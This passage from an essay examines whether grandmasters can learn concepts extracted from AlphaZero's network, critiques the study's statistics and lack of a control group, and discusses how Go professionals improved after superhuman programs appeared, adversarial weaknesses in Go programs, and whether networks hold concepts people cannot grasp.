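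To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers chose as the student an earlier saved copy of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the concept's puzzles. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on others. For concepts that passed, 50 rounds of training on a few puzzles brought the student to a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach through self-play.

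The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 18 in every 1,000 survived.

### The grandmasters' scores

Four grandmasters took part. All were in the top 0.004% of ranked players and, according to the paper, held world championship titles. Each player first attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last stages and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

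| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6%, which would be right if the fourth player had also had 16 puzzles in the second test.)

The grandmasters together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But if each concept counts as one observation, those rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain may still be significant, but much less clearly. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the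 ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time.

The bigger problem is that the paper reports no control group for the players. As a control for the student network, the researchers also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned less from those. A comparable test for people would have some grandmasters study AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. Without that test, we can't rule out that the players improved because they got used to the puzzles or started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for moves that aren't obvious.

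The student's results are another reason for caution. The concept puzzles also improved its play on random positions, more than training on random positions did. The puzzles may therefore have taught it something broader than one concept, and they may have done the same for the grandmasters. The researchers call their study a proof of concept, which seems right. It suggests that some of the best players can learn from AlphaZero's choices, but it doesn't show how much they learned from any particular direction.

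### Learning a concept nobody can define

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further, to where a black pawn could advance and attack it, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the position around Black's king. White can then give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six, and still have the better game. White would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

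The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using an opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces, but say it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common. They also mapped its links to known concepts, such as the amount of space a player controls, but these links don't define it.

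The nurses in Kahneman and Klein's account also recognised infections before they could say how. But the grandmasters were expected to spend a long time on each puzzle, so their scores don't show the quick judgment that intuition requires. They also never saw the 16,384 numbers, so any intuition they gained was for chess positions, not for the space in which the researchers had found the concept.

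The scores also don't show that a player chose a move for the same reason as AlphaZero. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, distinguishes an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network from one that also matches its intermediate steps. The puzzles test only whether the player's moves match AlphaZero's. A grandmaster might have found the bishop move by calculating the queen sacrifice, without learning whatever AlphaZero's direction represents.

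### Seventy years of professional Go

Go has a much larger record of people learning from programs, though not from the programs' internal workings. In March 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, defeated Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and by 2017 there were other superhuman programs. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using at most the first 60 moves of each game.

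They measured quality with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. For each move, they compared the player's estimated chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. The smaller the gap, the better the move. By this measure, professional play improved little for 66 years, then substantially after the programs appeared.

After 2016, players also began to make novel moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues defined the novel move as the first in each game to produce a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their data. If the first nine moves had occurred before but the first ten had not, the tenth was the novel move. Such moves would otherwise be expected to come later over time, as the record of past games grows.

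Before the programs appeared, novel moves scored an average of 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09.

*Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players with access to a strong open-source program improved significantly, while players in the Korean Army, who had no access, did not. This comparison is useful because the timing of the improvement alone doesn't prove that the programs caused it. The article also reports that younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

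Some of the improvement is probably copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017. But Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement in the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Moves also improved immediately after an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. Quality rose between moves 21 and 50 too, although 99% of games are new sequences by move 21. These results suggest that professionals learned something they could apply to new positions, but they don't rule out every kind of memorisation, because a player can still remember a pattern in one corner of a board that is new as a whole.

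### A weakness that years of study did not reveal

A player who picked up a mistake common to Go programs would score better when judged by KataGo, because KataGo might make the same mistake. Go programs share at least one serious weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to play against KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, using a strategy that loses to amateurs. Human experts could learn the strategy and consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

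Professionals had studied with programs of this kind for years without gaining a sense of where the programs fail. People could exploit the weakness once somebody had shown them, so it wasn't too complicated for them. They had probably missed it because of how they practised. A professional who reviews a game with a program gets feedback on her own mistakes and has little reason to try moves that would lose to an amateur, so even a very skilled player has little opportunity to learn the program's weaknesses. Users of language models may have a similar gap in their experience if they only ask for help with ordinary tasks.

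### Could some concepts be beyond people?

The grandmasters' progress does not settle whether a network might also rely on "alien concepts", ideas that no person could grasp even with the best teaching. In the match with Lee Sedol, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its move 37. Experts still discuss the move, so it is an example of an idea that people had overlooked but could understand.

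A program's strength doesn't show that it has alien concepts either. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a later version, an Elo rating of 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900. By the usual formula, a player rated 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it. But some of that advantage comes from searching through far more continuations than a person could, even one who understood every idea behind the program's moves. Wang and colleagues say KataGo's network without any search is only competitive with top professionals.

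AlphaZero also shares many concepts with people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from its activations, even though it had never seen a human game. Most of this work looked for concepts that people already had, so it couldn't show how much else the network had learned. A separate analysis that didn't start from human concepts also found several factors that people could interpret.

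Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise. They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true. That gives researchers a reason to hope the principle is true, but it isn't evidence for it. They also say that networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to people, which is compatible with the principle if people can eventually learn those concepts.

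The chess study offers only limited support for the conjecture, which covers the algorithms of generalising networks. The study suggests that people can learn some concepts that are missing from human games. The players showed that they could choose better moves, but this doesn't show that they understood AlphaZero's algorithm, even for the concepts they learned. The researchers couldn't fully state the concept in the bishop puzzle, although a grandmaster's score on it had improved. If understanding requires an explanation that people can state and check, successful teaching by example isn't enough.

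The way Schut and colleagues chose their concepts also favoured a hopeful result. They looked for concepts that a single direction could represent, then discarded those that failed the teachability test. The players never saw the discarded concepts, so the study can't show which concepts are unteachable to people. The discarded 97.6% weren't necessarily alien. Some may have been too specific to be useful, and because the student in the test was another neural network, a concept it failed to learn might have been easy for a person. A network with AlphaZero's structure may also learn things that people can't.

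The players' failure to improve on five concepts is weak evidence of a human limit, because each test had only about four puzzles per concept. To look for such a limit, researchers would have to teach people concepts shown to help a network win, without first selecting the teachable ones, and see which ones people never learn.

Even then, the problem might be the teaching. The grandmasters had a fixed amount of time and only a few examples of each concept, while one participant in the four-dimensional maze made almost no progress for about 120 runs before improving again. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, whose replies would help them see why their preferred plan fails.
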